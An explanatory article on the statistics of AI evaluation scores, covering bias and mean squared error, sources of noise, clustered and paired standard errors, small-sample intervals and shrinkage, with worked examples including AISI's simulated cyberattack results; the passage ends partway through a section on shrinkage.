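# Reporting noisy AI evaluation results: unbiased estimates, accurate estimates and stated uncertainty

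## What an evaluation score estimates

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, such as programming problems, exam questions or requests for help with something dangerous, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) decides whether each output passes. The result is usually a score, the share of tasks or trials that the system passes. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and buyers and governments use them to judge what the model is fit for and how much harm it could do.

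The same evaluation would have given a different score with other tasks, another run or another grader, but published results often leave out this variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes an industry habit of putting the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be due to chance. Someone reporting a noisy result more carefully could choose a number that is right on average over many repetitions of the evaluation, or one that is close to the true value in a typical case. Both standards are reasonable, but they sometimes lead to different numbers. To apply either one, the reporter first needs to know which true value the number should match.

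### Seventy out of a hundred

Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 programming tasks. The 70% is an exact record of that test run, but it becomes an estimate when someone uses it to infer something they did not observe. They may want to know how often the model would pass these same 100 tasks over repeated attempts, since a language model generates its output partly at random and may fail a task it passed before. Or they may want to know how often it would pass all potential tasks of this kind, of which the 100 are a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first quantity "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy", and computes the uncertainty of each differently.

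If a model always passes the same 70 tasks and always fails the same 30, every run gives 70%, so its performance on that fixed set is known exactly. Its performance on the wider population of tasks is still uncertain, because another 100 tasks might have included 64 that it can do, or 75. Miller's formula for pass/fail scores gives the size of that uncertainty as a standard error, which is the standard deviation of an estimate over repeated samples of tasks. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. For 70 of 100, it is 4.6 percentage points.

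Another model might have a 70% chance of success on every task. The standard error is again 4.6 points, but here all of it comes from luck in the attempts, so drawing new tasks would add no uncertainty. A single run through the 100 tasks isn't enough to distinguish the two models.

Real models fall somewhere in between, which is why Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, treat the two targets as different goals. More independent attempts at the same tasks can make the uncertainty about the fixed set arbitrarily small. But even if we knew the model's exact chances of success on those tasks, we would still be uncertain how it would do on other tasks in the wider population. The distinction also affects comparisons. According to NIST's *New Report*, two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions in GPQA-Diamond, a set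 of science questions, but not on the wider population of questions.

Researchers disagree about which target is the natural one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts the fixed set only in special cases, such as a driving theory test with a published list of questions or a particular open problem in mathematics that somebody wants solved. On most evaluations, Wang argues, people care about the underlying ability. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) uses the opposite convention because evaluators often build the set in advance and treat it as the whole population of interest. Both conventions are coherent, but problems arise when the calculation follows one and the published claim follows the other. For example, "The model solves 70% of programming tasks" is a claim about a wider population of tasks,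 so a margin of error that reflects only reruns of the same 100 tasks will usually be too narrow.

The population is also less well defined than the formulas suggest. Miller assumes that the questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population". Milletarì and Kundu call such random sampling a modelling assumption and warn that deliberately selected or similar tasks may need a different model. The score also depends on the mix of tasks. In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another. If the harder task makes up three-quarters of the mix, the agent's overall success rate is 35%. If the easier task does, the rate is 65%. For this reason, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) distinguishes performance, which in one of its cases drops from 62% to 40% when the task distribution changes,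 from ability, a property of the system that should not change with the tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) documents a change in the population of tasks behind a well-known measure. METR, a research organisation, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR revised its suite and enlarged it from 170 to 228 tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The new values were mostly within the old margins of error, and METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise. But it also accepts that the revision slightly changed "the quantity being estimated", a natural result of updating a pool of tasks without rigid selection criteria.

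A fuller specification helps. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapt one from clinical trial guidelines, where vague targets have caused trouble for longer. It has four parts: what the evaluator measures, over which population, how the evaluator collects the data and handles missing or inconsistent values, and how the results combine into one number. For the 70%, the evaluator would state, for example, that a task counts as passed when all hidden tests succeed, that the claim covers programming tasks of a stated kind, that a crashed run counts as a failure, and that the summary is a plain average. Binette and Reiter complain that too many evaluations skip this specification and stop at measurement.

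### Estimators and their errors

The estimand, or target quantity, is the true value that a reported number should match. An estimator is the rule that turns evaluation data into the reported number. One estimator is to divide the number of passes by the number of tasks. Another is to do the same division and then move the result a little toward the previous model's score. Two laboratories using these different estimators could report different numbers from the same 100 results.

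We can judge an estimator by the estimates it would give if we repeated the whole evaluation many times, with fresh tasks if the target quantity concerns the population and only with fresh attempts if it concerns the fixed set. The estimates would vary, and this variation is noise. Noise is usually measured by the variance, which is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. The standard error is the square root of the variance. Bias is the difference between the average of the estimates and the target quantity, and an estimator is unbiased if its bias is zero. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimates and the target quantity, so it includes both bias and noise.

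These quantities fit together exactly. The error in any one repetition is the distance from the estimate to the average estimate, plus the distance from the average estimate to the truth. Square that sum and average it over repetitions. The cross term vanishes, because the estimates scatter evenly around their own average, and what remains is

mean squared error = bias² + variance.

A biased rule for reporting a score can be more accurate than an unbiased one. Suppose a model's true pass rate in the population is 70%. The plain rule has no bias and a standard error of 5 points, so its mean squared error is 0 + 25 = 25. The square root, 5 points, is a typical distance from the truth. The adjusted rule has a bias of 2 points and a standard error of 3 points, so its mean squared error is 4 + 9 = 13, and the square root is 3.6 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the plain rule is off by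 more than 10 points about one time in 22, compared with roughly one time in 250 for the adjusted rule. With the same standard error, the adjusted rule would still be more accurate with any bias smaller than 4 points.

Such rules are easy to make. For example, reporting six tenths of the raw score plus four tenths of 65, a value fixed in advance, has exactly these properties when the true score is 70. Statisticians call this kind of adjustment shrinkage. Cook gives a cruder example in *Bias and consistency*: estimating the number 7 by guessing 100 three quarters of the time and −272 the rest of the time. The average guess is 7, so the procedure is unbiased, but every guess is far from 7. Guessing 7 half the time and 8 half the time is biased, but the guess is never off by more than 1.

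Binette and Reiter found a less contrived example. They trained a linear regression and a decision tree to predict house values in California from random samples of 2,000 census districts. They then estimated each model's error by cross-validation, which holds out one example at a time and tests a model trained on the rest. Over 50,000 repetitions, the estimates were nearly unbiased for both models. The tree predicted much better on average, with a typical error of about $74,000, compared with about $200,000 for the regression. Yet the estimates ranked the worse model first in 75% of the repetitions. Most evaluators run only one experiment, where being right on average was little help.

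### Bias, systematic error and partiality

Calling an estimate biased in the statistical sense does not accuse anyone of slanting it, as the word does in ordinary speech. The plain share of passes is unbiased even if a developer eager for a good headline reports it, and the adjusted number is biased even if the auditor who reports it has no stake in the outcome. Much of the harm from partiality comes earlier, when someone chooses which run, model version or benchmark to report, and an unbiased formula does not protect against that. Gelman (2015) makes the same point about econometrics in *Unbiasedness*, arguing that methods claimed to be unbiased turn out not to be once one considers which analyses the researchers chose to perform and report.

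Systematic error does not average out with repetition. The standard example is contamination, in which test items get into a model's training data and inflate its score. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that keeps its test data away from developers for this reason. Suppose that 20 of the 100 programming tasks had leaked and that the model passes all 20 from memory. It then passes 50 of the other 80, or 62.5%. The 70% is an unbiased estimate of performance on the 100 tasks, but it overstates performance on unfamiliar tasks by 7.5 points, and rerunning the evaluation would not reduce that error.

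An estimate can therefore be unbiased for the benchmark but wrong about the capability, even if the benchmark hasn't leaked. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) observes that anything a computer can grade automatically can also serve as a training environment, and that developers train their models heavily on such environments. To write automatically gradable tasks that don't overstate the models' capabilities at all, an evaluator would have to build more realistic training environments than the developers do, which METR calls hard.

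A score can also understate a model's capability if elicitation (the prompting, tools and tuning that bring out what the model can do) is weak. The harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools, also affects the score. METR ran five models on the same tasks in two harnesses, and two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in the older one. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) treats the model and its harness together as the thing under test in agent evaluations, and warns that an estimate of the model's ability partly reflects the harness.

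A systematic error is also a bias when the capability is the target quantity, but it is useful to keep the terms separate because the two cases call for different responses. A reporter knowingly accepts the 2-point bias of the adjusted rule in exchange for less noise, and can calculate its size under stated assumptions. Contamination brings no such benefit, and the size of the error it causes is usually unknown. Longer tests do not help either. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) explains that extra items can improve precision within the tested operation, but a claim about professional work still needs outside tasks, chosen by a written rule and scored against independently prepared criteria. Subtracting a suspected error is not always wise. *Useful Statistical Biases* explains that an unbiased estimate of the error may itself vary so much that the correction overshoots or even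 goes in the wrong direction.

### The choice a reporter faces

A prior is what an analyst assumes about the plausible values of a quantity before using the present data, for example that a new model will probably score near its predecessor's 65%. Analysts usually express a prior as a probability distribution, which they then update with the data.

With 70 passes in 100, a reporter can print 70%, or apply the adjusted rule above and print 68%. Olekiewicz describes two principles for choosing between them. R. A. Fisher's, long in common use, is to consider only unbiased estimates and choose the one with the least variance. This excludes 68%, because the adjusted rule is biased. Olekiewicz's own principle is to minimise mean squared error, which favours 68% if the adjusted rule's assumption is about right.

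Insisting on an unbiased estimate can lead to nonsense. Minka, in *Pathologies of Orthodox Statistics*, uses a count of random arrivals over a period to estimate a quantity that must be positive, in effect the chance of seeing no arrivals over a period twice as long. The only unbiased estimate is +1 after an even count and −1 after an odd one. Gelman (2015), in *There's no such thing as unbiased estimation*, argues that unbiased estimates don't exist in realistic settings, with their nonrandom samples and measurement errors, although many practitioners regard them as the safe choice. Most benchmarks have these problems, so a reporter who insists on zero bias may lose precision without getting an unbiased estimate.

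The plain score still has considerable advantages. The bias of the adjusted rule depends on the model's real pass rate, which nobody knows. If that rate were 85%, the pull toward 65% would make the adjusted score 8 points too low on average, and the plain rule would be much better. The adjusted score also includes the reporter's prior, while readers of the plain score can apply their own. Readers who do so will seldom settle on 70% as their best guess. A comment under *How much do you believe your results* describes a second, Bayesian sense of "unbiased", in which the best guess after seeing a measurement equals the measurement. A noisy score generally isn't unbiased in this sense for anyone with prior expectations.

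Averaging several independent evaluations reduces the noise but not the bias. Suppose an analyst averages published results that each have the errors of the earlier example. With four evaluations, both rules have a typical error of 2.5 points. With 25, the plain rule's typical error is 1 point and the adjusted rule's is still about 2.1. The adjusted rule is therefore more accurate for someone who reads a single result, but less accurate for someone who averages more than four.

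## Sources of noise and the intervals that describe it

The standard error of 4.6 points for 70 passes in 100 tasks combines chance variation in which tasks the evaluator drew and in how the model's attempts at them turned out. These two sources of noise need different remedies, so a reporter has to know how much comes from each to reduce the noise or even state it correctly.

### Where the noise comes from

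Task-sampling noise (Wang's "data noise") comes from the draw of tasks. Run-to-run noise (Wang's "prediction noise") comes from the randomness in a model's output. On a long programming task, for example, one early choice can decide whether the attempt succeeds.

The test set-up can also add variation. Wang lists the prompt format, the sampling settings and the rule that extracts an answer from the model's output as sources. The harness can affect results too. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, a benchmark of 100 software engineering tasks, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models through one harness but gave each model the tools that its developer's interface supports, so they concede that part of a gap between two models could come from the tools. Hardware can also change a result, for example when a slow machine makes a correct program time out. Vrdoljak and colleagues set fixed processor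 and memory limits, kept clock time out of the grading, and reran attempts that failed for infrastructure reasons.

The prompt and the harness are sources of noise only if they vary between repetitions. If an evaluator words the prompt differently in each run, the spread of the results will include the effect of wording. A fixed wording shifts every result by the same amount, so repeating the run won't reveal its effect. Evaluators usually fix both the prompt and the harness, so the usual interval covers only the variation between tasks and between runs.

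### Why more runs help only so far

Suppose an evaluator draws n tasks independently, runs the model K times on each, and averages everything. Every task has its own true success rate, and these rates have some variance between tasks. Around its own rate, each task's results also vary from run to run. Miller adds the two parts:

variance of the mean score = (variance between tasks + average within-task variance / K) / n.

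Running each task more times reduces only the within-task part of the mean score's variance, because every run includes the same easy and hard tasks. Adding tasks reduces the between-task part as well. For a claim about only the fixed set of tasks, the formula leaves out the between-task part.

Miller considers a case where the true success rates range evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between tasks is then 1/12 and the average within-task variance is 1/6. Running every task twice cuts the total variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. With 100 tasks, the standard error is 5.0 points for one run, 4.1 for two and 3.5 for four, and it never falls below 2.9. With 300 attempts, running each of the 100 tasks three times gives a standard error of 3.7 points, while running 300 different tasks once each gives 2.9, which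 equals the lower limit for 100 tasks.

The two models from the earlier example, which both pass 70 of 100 tasks, are the extreme cases. Ten runs per task would leave the standard error at 4.6 points for the model that always passes the same 70, but cut it to 1.4 for the model with a 70% chance on every task. Miller warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent draws. Doing so here would give 1.4 points for both models, less than a third of the correct figure for the consistent one.

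Miller advises against reducing run-to-run noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature zero, a model that had a 60% chance of getting a true/false question right will always get it right, and one that had a 40% chance will always get it wrong. If success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this raises the variance between tasks from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is then no smaller than for a single run at the normal temperature, and reruns can no longer reduce it. The average score may also change. Success rates spread evenly from one third to 1 average 67%, but rounding each to 0 or 1 raises the average to 75%. Wang's measurements on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning benchmark, fit this account. Run-to-run noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and task-sampling noise at 0.2, with about the same total.

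If a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, the evaluator can score each question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. This eliminates run-to-run noise.

With few runs per task, the observed spread of the task averages includes some run-to-run noise, which the evaluator has to subtract to estimate the task-sampling variance. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using five runs per problem. Without the correction, the estimated task-sampling variance of the difference between two models was typically off by about 70%, even with a resampled set of 2,000 problems.

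### Standard errors and related tasks

Much of the later work on evaluation statistics starts from Miller's method for calculating a confidence interval. The evaluator averages the runs of each task to get a task score, then divides the variance of the task scores by the number of tasks, n. The square root of the result is the standard error, and the 95% confidence interval is the overall score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This method relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve, with 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. For 70 passes in 100 tasks, the interval runs from 61% to 79%.

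The shorter formula √(p(1 − p)/n) is correct only for pass/fail scores. Miller found that Meta's report on its Llama 3 models also applied it to scores with partial credit, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

Related tasks cause the opposite and more serious error. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions about it. Miller therefore adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, or cluster:

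clustered SE² = simple SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all ordered pairs i ≠ j in the same cluster,

where sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the mean score. If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the extra term is about zero. If they are identical, each cluster counts as a single observation. On Anthropic's models, the correction raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It made the standard error 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, but only 1.1 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test.

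Survey statisticians call the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance the "design effect". With m tasks per cluster and a correlation of ρ between tasks in the same cluster, it is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked how well this formula predicts the noise in real evaluations. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates. Variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74, so for ten templates with ten variants each the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7. Those 100 problems carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. The simple standard error was about 3.4 points. Multiplying it by √7.7 gives 9.4, close to the 9.2 Qiu measured over repeated draws.

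Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value in only 51% of those draws. Two natural fixes are Miller's correction and a bootstrap of whole clusters. A bootstrap resamples the observed data many times and recomputes the score each time (METR uses one for its time horizons). In Qiu's test, the cluster bootstrap raised coverage only to 85%. It did worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Coverage was 53% with 40 tasks from two repositories and zero with all 40 from one repository, because a single cluster contains no information about how clusters differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the interval accordingly, which brought coverage to between 93% and 98% on the concentrated test sets.

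Clusters aren't always obvious. The 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE come from 17 engineers, and the published intervals treat the tasks as independent. If each engineer had written about six tasks, and tasks by the same engineer had a correlation of only 0.1, the intervals would need to be about 20% wider.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

A score of 70% is hard to interpret without another model's score to compare it with. Suppose another model passes 76 of the same 100 tasks. A reader who has only the two totals would estimate the standard error of the difference by adding the squared standard errors and taking the square root, which gives 6.3 points. The 6-point lead is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance.

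The results on individual tasks can say much more. For pass/fail results with one run per task, Wang shows that the lead, in standard errors, is approximately

(wins − losses) / √(wins + losses),

where a win is a task that only the rival passes and a loss is a task that only the original model passes. If the rival passes the same 70 tasks plus six more, the lead is 6/√6, or 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. If it gains 18 tasks and loses 12, the lead is 6/√30, or 1.1.

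More generally, pairing the results subtracts whatever the two models have in common:

SE² of the difference = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B,

where r is the correlation between the models' scores on the same tasks. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% (±4.7 points) and GPT-6 Astra 63.7% (±5.5), with a correlation of 0.42. Ignoring the pairing would give their difference a margin of ±7.2 points, but the formula gives ±5.5. That agrees with Vrdoljak and colleagues, whose paired bootstrap put the difference between −1.4 and +9.7 points. The lead is still unproven. Further down their table, Claude Fable 5.1 (46.5 ± 3.7) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (40.0 ± 4.3) have overlapping intervals, yet the paired interval for their difference runs from +1.6 to +10.5. Two overlapping intervals therefore don't show that two models are equally good.

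Wang measured paired noise for all pairs of models on many benchmarks, using millions of question-level results. The total paired noise was so regular that Wang offers a rule of thumb that the standard error of the difference between two models of similar ability is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. For two models near 70% on 100 tasks, that is 4.6 points, so a lead must be about 9 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, compared with nearly 13 without pairing.

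The rule follows from a simple model of question difficulty. Suppose two models with the same average score p have the same chance of success, u, on each question. The variance of the difference between their results on that question is 2u(1 − u). If most questions are either very easy or very hard for the models, so that u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, the average of 2u(1 − u) is exactly p(1 − p), the variance of a single pass/fail score. Wang found that this distribution fits the benchmark data well. He suggests that models resemble each other because their developers train them on similar data with similar methods. There are exceptions, such as weak models that guess on multiple-choice tests. Wang also tested only benchmarks with right and wrong answers and left out the correction for clusters.

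In these comparisons, run-to-run noise was usually the larger part. It was about twice the task-sampling noise on MATH500, and about six times as large between two versions of a model in training on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging several runs therefore helps a great deal once the evaluator has paired the results. Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for two models that score about 50%:

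| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Lead needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

ExpertCrowd-SWE seems to contradict this, because its task-sampling margins (±3.3 to ±5.5 points) are two to ten times as wide as its run-to-run margins (±0.4 to ±1.9). But those margins describe single models, whose scores keep all the variation in task difficulty that pairing would partly cancel. The run-to-run margins are also for averages of five runs, and would be about ±0.9 to ±4.2 with one run per task. An evaluator should know whether the result will be a score or a comparison before deciding whether to add runs or tasks.

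Miller also gives a formula for choosing the number of tasks in advance:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and ω² is the variance between tasks of the true difference between the models. For each model, σ² is the average within-task variance and K is the number of runs. Setting z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 gives a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference of size δ. With no run-to-run noise and ω² = 1/9, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 tasks. Miller derives the 1/9 from evenly spread success rates with a correlation of 0.5, but those assumptions give 1/12 and about 727 tasks. Either way, a benchmark of 100 tasks is far too small to detect a 3-point lead reliably.

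### Small samples

The ±1.96 standard error interval fails most visibly when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. If a model passes 20 of 20 tasks, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. A model with a true success rate of 95% will pass all 20 tasks in 36% of repetitions, and each time the interval will exclude the true rate.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often such failures occur by simulating evaluations with known true success rates. They drew 100 true rates evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each one, generated 200 datasets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks). Then they counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 tasks, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was lower with fewer tasks. Bootstrap intervals also fell short, since resampling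 20 passes and no failures can only produce passes.

Two other intervals did well at every size. The Wilson interval includes every possible true rate that is compatible with the observed score, meaning that the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of that rate when the standard error is computed from the rate itself. Solving for the two ends gives

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

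For 70 passes in 100, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 60% to 78%, close to the 61% to 79% given by the usual normal approximation. For 20 passes in 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, which is much more sensible than the normal approximation's single point at 100%.

The Bayesian interval starts from a prior. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform one, which treats all success rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible before seeing any results. After S passes and F failures, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), and the interval is its middle 95%. For 20 passes in 20 attempts, the interval is 84% to 99.9%.

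The simulation favors the Bayesian interval because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which guarantees the right average coverage. Wilson's formula had no such advantage, so its good performance is more informative. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations in which the prior was wrong, such as ones where models mostly do well, and the Bayesian interval's coverage was generally still at least as good as the usual method's. Their results for clustered tasks need the same caution. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters reached the right coverage at every size, but an evaluator with real data can't be sure that the clusters behave as the model assumes.

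How much this matters for a benchmark of ordinary size is debatable. Wang accepts the criticism but replies that, with 100 questions, the errors are significant only in the tails. For 70 passes in 100, the correction moves each end of the interval by only about a percentage point. Bowyer and colleagues answer that nobody can say in advance how many tasks are enough, and that the better intervals are just as easy to compute. For a single pass/fail score, there is little reason not to use Wilson's interval.

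### Six completions in ten attempts

Small-sample methods matter most when each attempt is long and expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its earlier trends. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

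Mythos Preview scored 60% and GPT-5.5 scored 30%, but these scores are too noisy to establish that Mythos Preview is twice as good. The 95% Wilson intervals run from 31% to 83% for Mythos Preview and from 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare such small counts, takes the nine completions in twenty attempts as given and computes how often a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would arise if both models had the same success rate. This would happen more than one time in three (p = 0.37).

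Bowyer and colleagues consider methods based on Fisher's test too cautious in small samples. The ordinary calculation with standard errors gives p = 0.16, although it is unreliable with so few attempts. Their Bayesian method, with uniform priors for both models, gives a probability of about 90% that Mythos Preview has the higher success rate. These results are compatible, because the data favour Mythos Preview but not strongly enough to meet the usual standard of evidence. The size of its lead is also very uncertain. Newcombe's hybrid score interval, which is designed for differences between small samples, runs from −12 to +60 points. If the true rates were 60% and 30%, AISI would have needed about 40 attempts per model for an 80% chance of a significant result.

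The 6 of 10 came from a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview. An earlier checkpoint had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so the apparent doubling also has p = 0.37. AISI's earlier report also gives the average number of steps completed, 22 of 32. Counting steps uses more information from each attempt than counting successes, because it distinguishes a run that failed at step 31 from one that failed at step 3.

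Other conclusions don't depend on an exact rate. According to CyberScoop, the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. It completed one of them, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had solved that one before. Even one genuine completion shows that a model can do the task. Wang similarly says that nobody would object to a sample size of one for important open problems in mathematics.

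The intervals also cover only run-to-run noise on one simulated network, "The Last Ones". The number of tasks in the variance formula is 1, so the variance between tasks cannot be estimated. A thousand more attempts would estimate the success rate on this network more precisely but would not show how it varies across networks. CyberScoop describes the simulated networks as small and undefended, so success against a defended company could be much rarer than the low end of the interval suggests.

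### What a statistical model adds

An evaluator who has results from many models on the same questions can also use those results to estimate how hard each question is. The NIST publication by Keller and colleagues compares this approach with two simpler ones on 22 models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

The simplest method averages the results across questions and divides their standard deviation by √n to get the standard error. A "regression-free" method also uses averages, but it takes several trials per question and calculates the uncertainty according to which quantity is being estimated. A third method fits a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution.

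On GPQA-Diamond, the three methods gave similar scores but intervals of different widths. When the target was the fixed set of questions, the simple average gave much wider intervals than the regression-free method because it counted variation between questions as uncertainty. When the target was the wider population of questions, the simple average was valid but gave the widest intervals. The regression-free intervals were narrower because of the repeated trials, and the mixed model's were narrower still.

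That last gain in precision depends on extra assumptions. A typical mixed model assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, and that a question that is hard for one AI model is correspondingly hard for the others. If a benchmark mixes trivial questions with nearly impossible ones, or if some AI models have memorised part of it, the intervals may be narrow but wrong. NIST claims the advantage only when the mixed model is well specified, and notes that the method provides some ways to check the assumptions.

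The statistical model can also show differences that an average hides. The tested models scored roughly 83% on each of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent from one attempt to the next, but their results differed more between questions. By the variance formula, extra runs would therefore reduce the noise more on the logic problems, while the table problems need a larger sample of questions. NIST also found that the question writers' difficulty labels for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so an evaluator who uses such labels to balance a benchmark may not balance its difficulty for models.

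### What a 95% interval leaves out

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. Readers often mistake this for a 95% probability that the true value lies in the particular interval reported. Bowyer and colleagues point out that such a statement applies to Bayesian intervals, which need a prior. The two kinds of interval nearly coincide when the score is based on many tasks and the prior allows a broad range of values, so the mistake does little harm in that case. It does more harm when there is good outside information. For example, if a small model scores far above all comparable ones, a sensible reader will think the probability that its interval contains the true value is less than 95%.

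A second evaluation of the same size has noise of its own, so if errors are normally distributed, its score will fall inside the first evaluation's 95% interval only about 83% of the time. The 95% also applies to each interval separately, so in a table of 20 models with independent errors, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval misses its true value, and the table doesn't show which.

All of this assumes that the calculation is right and that the tasks are a random sample from the population the claim is about. The intervals in ExpertCrowd-SWE were carefully computed, but they don't reflect three of the study's choices, because those choices didn't vary between runs. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected the final tasks for being difficult for current frontier models, so the scores don't estimate performance on ordinary engineering work. They excluded and reran attempts that hit the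 limits on steps or output, including 55 by Gemini 3.8 Flash and 27 by Claude Opus 5.5. Counting those attempts as failures would have changed both the target quantity and the scores. They also used one reasoning setting per model, and they acknowledge that other settings could change the results.

The same goes for contamination, weak elicitation and a grader that makes the same mistakes every time. More tasks will even make the problem less visible. If a leak raises a score from 70% to 75%, the interval from 100 tasks runs from about 67% to 83% and still contains the true 70%. With 2,000 tasks, it would run from about 73% to 77% and exclude it.

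## Why the most accurate estimate is often a biased one

An evaluator who knows how noisy a score is can improve the score as well as the interval around it. The adjusted rule in the earlier example gave the raw score an arbitrary weight of 0.6, but the best weight depends on how noisy the score is and how much models of the same kind truly differ.

### How far to move a score

Suppose that comparable AI models have an average true score of 60% on some benchmark, and that their true scores vary around this average with a standard deviation of τ = 4 points. An evaluation with about 100 tasks measures each model with a standard error of σ = 5 points. A new model scores 75%. If the true scores and the errors both follow bell curves, the most accurate estimate of the new model's true score is

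estimate = group mean + w × (observed score − group mean), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here w is 16/41, or 0.39, so the estimate is 60 + 0.39 × 15 = 65.9. The model scored 15 points above the average, and shrinkage removes about nine of them.

A score of 75% is surprisingly high for this group, and luck probably explains most of the surprise. Fairly good models with fairly good luck are much more common than extraordinary models with average luck. Only about one model in 11,000 would have a true score of 75 or more, which is 3.75 standard deviations above the mean. A true score of 66 is only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and a model with that true score would reach 75 with an error of 1.8 standard errors.

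The weight comes from the formula for mean squared error. For a model whose true score is d points from the group mean, the estimate is on average (1 − w)d points too close to the mean, and its variance is w²σ². Averaged over the group, the mean squared error is therefore

(1 − w)²τ² + w²σ².

A small w reduces the noise but adds bias. Setting the derivative of the mean squared error to zero gives w = τ²/(τ² + σ²), and the mean squared error is then wσ². In the example this is 9.8, so the typical error falls from 5 points to 3.1. The calculation uses only means and variances, so this w is the best fixed weight even if the true scores don't follow a bell curve. In that case, a more flexible rule might do better.

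With more tasks, the correction soon becomes small. If the model had scored 75% on 2,000 tasks, the standard error would be about 1.1 points, w would be 0.93, and the estimate would be 74%.

### The cost for exceptional models

The drop in typical error from 5 to 3.1 points is an average over the whole group. For a particular model, the expected squared error of the shrunken estimate is (1 − w)²d² + w²σ². This is larger than the raw score's expected squared error, σ², when d exceeds √(2τ² + σ²), which is about 7.5 points in the example. The table gives the typical error for models with different true scores, and the coverage of the matching 95% Bayesian interval, which extends 6.1 points either side of the shrunken estimate.

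| True score | Typical error, raw score | Typical error, shrunken estimate | Coverage of the shrunken interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 99.8% |
| 64 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 97% |
| 67.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 79% |
| 70 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 50% |
| 75 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 6% |

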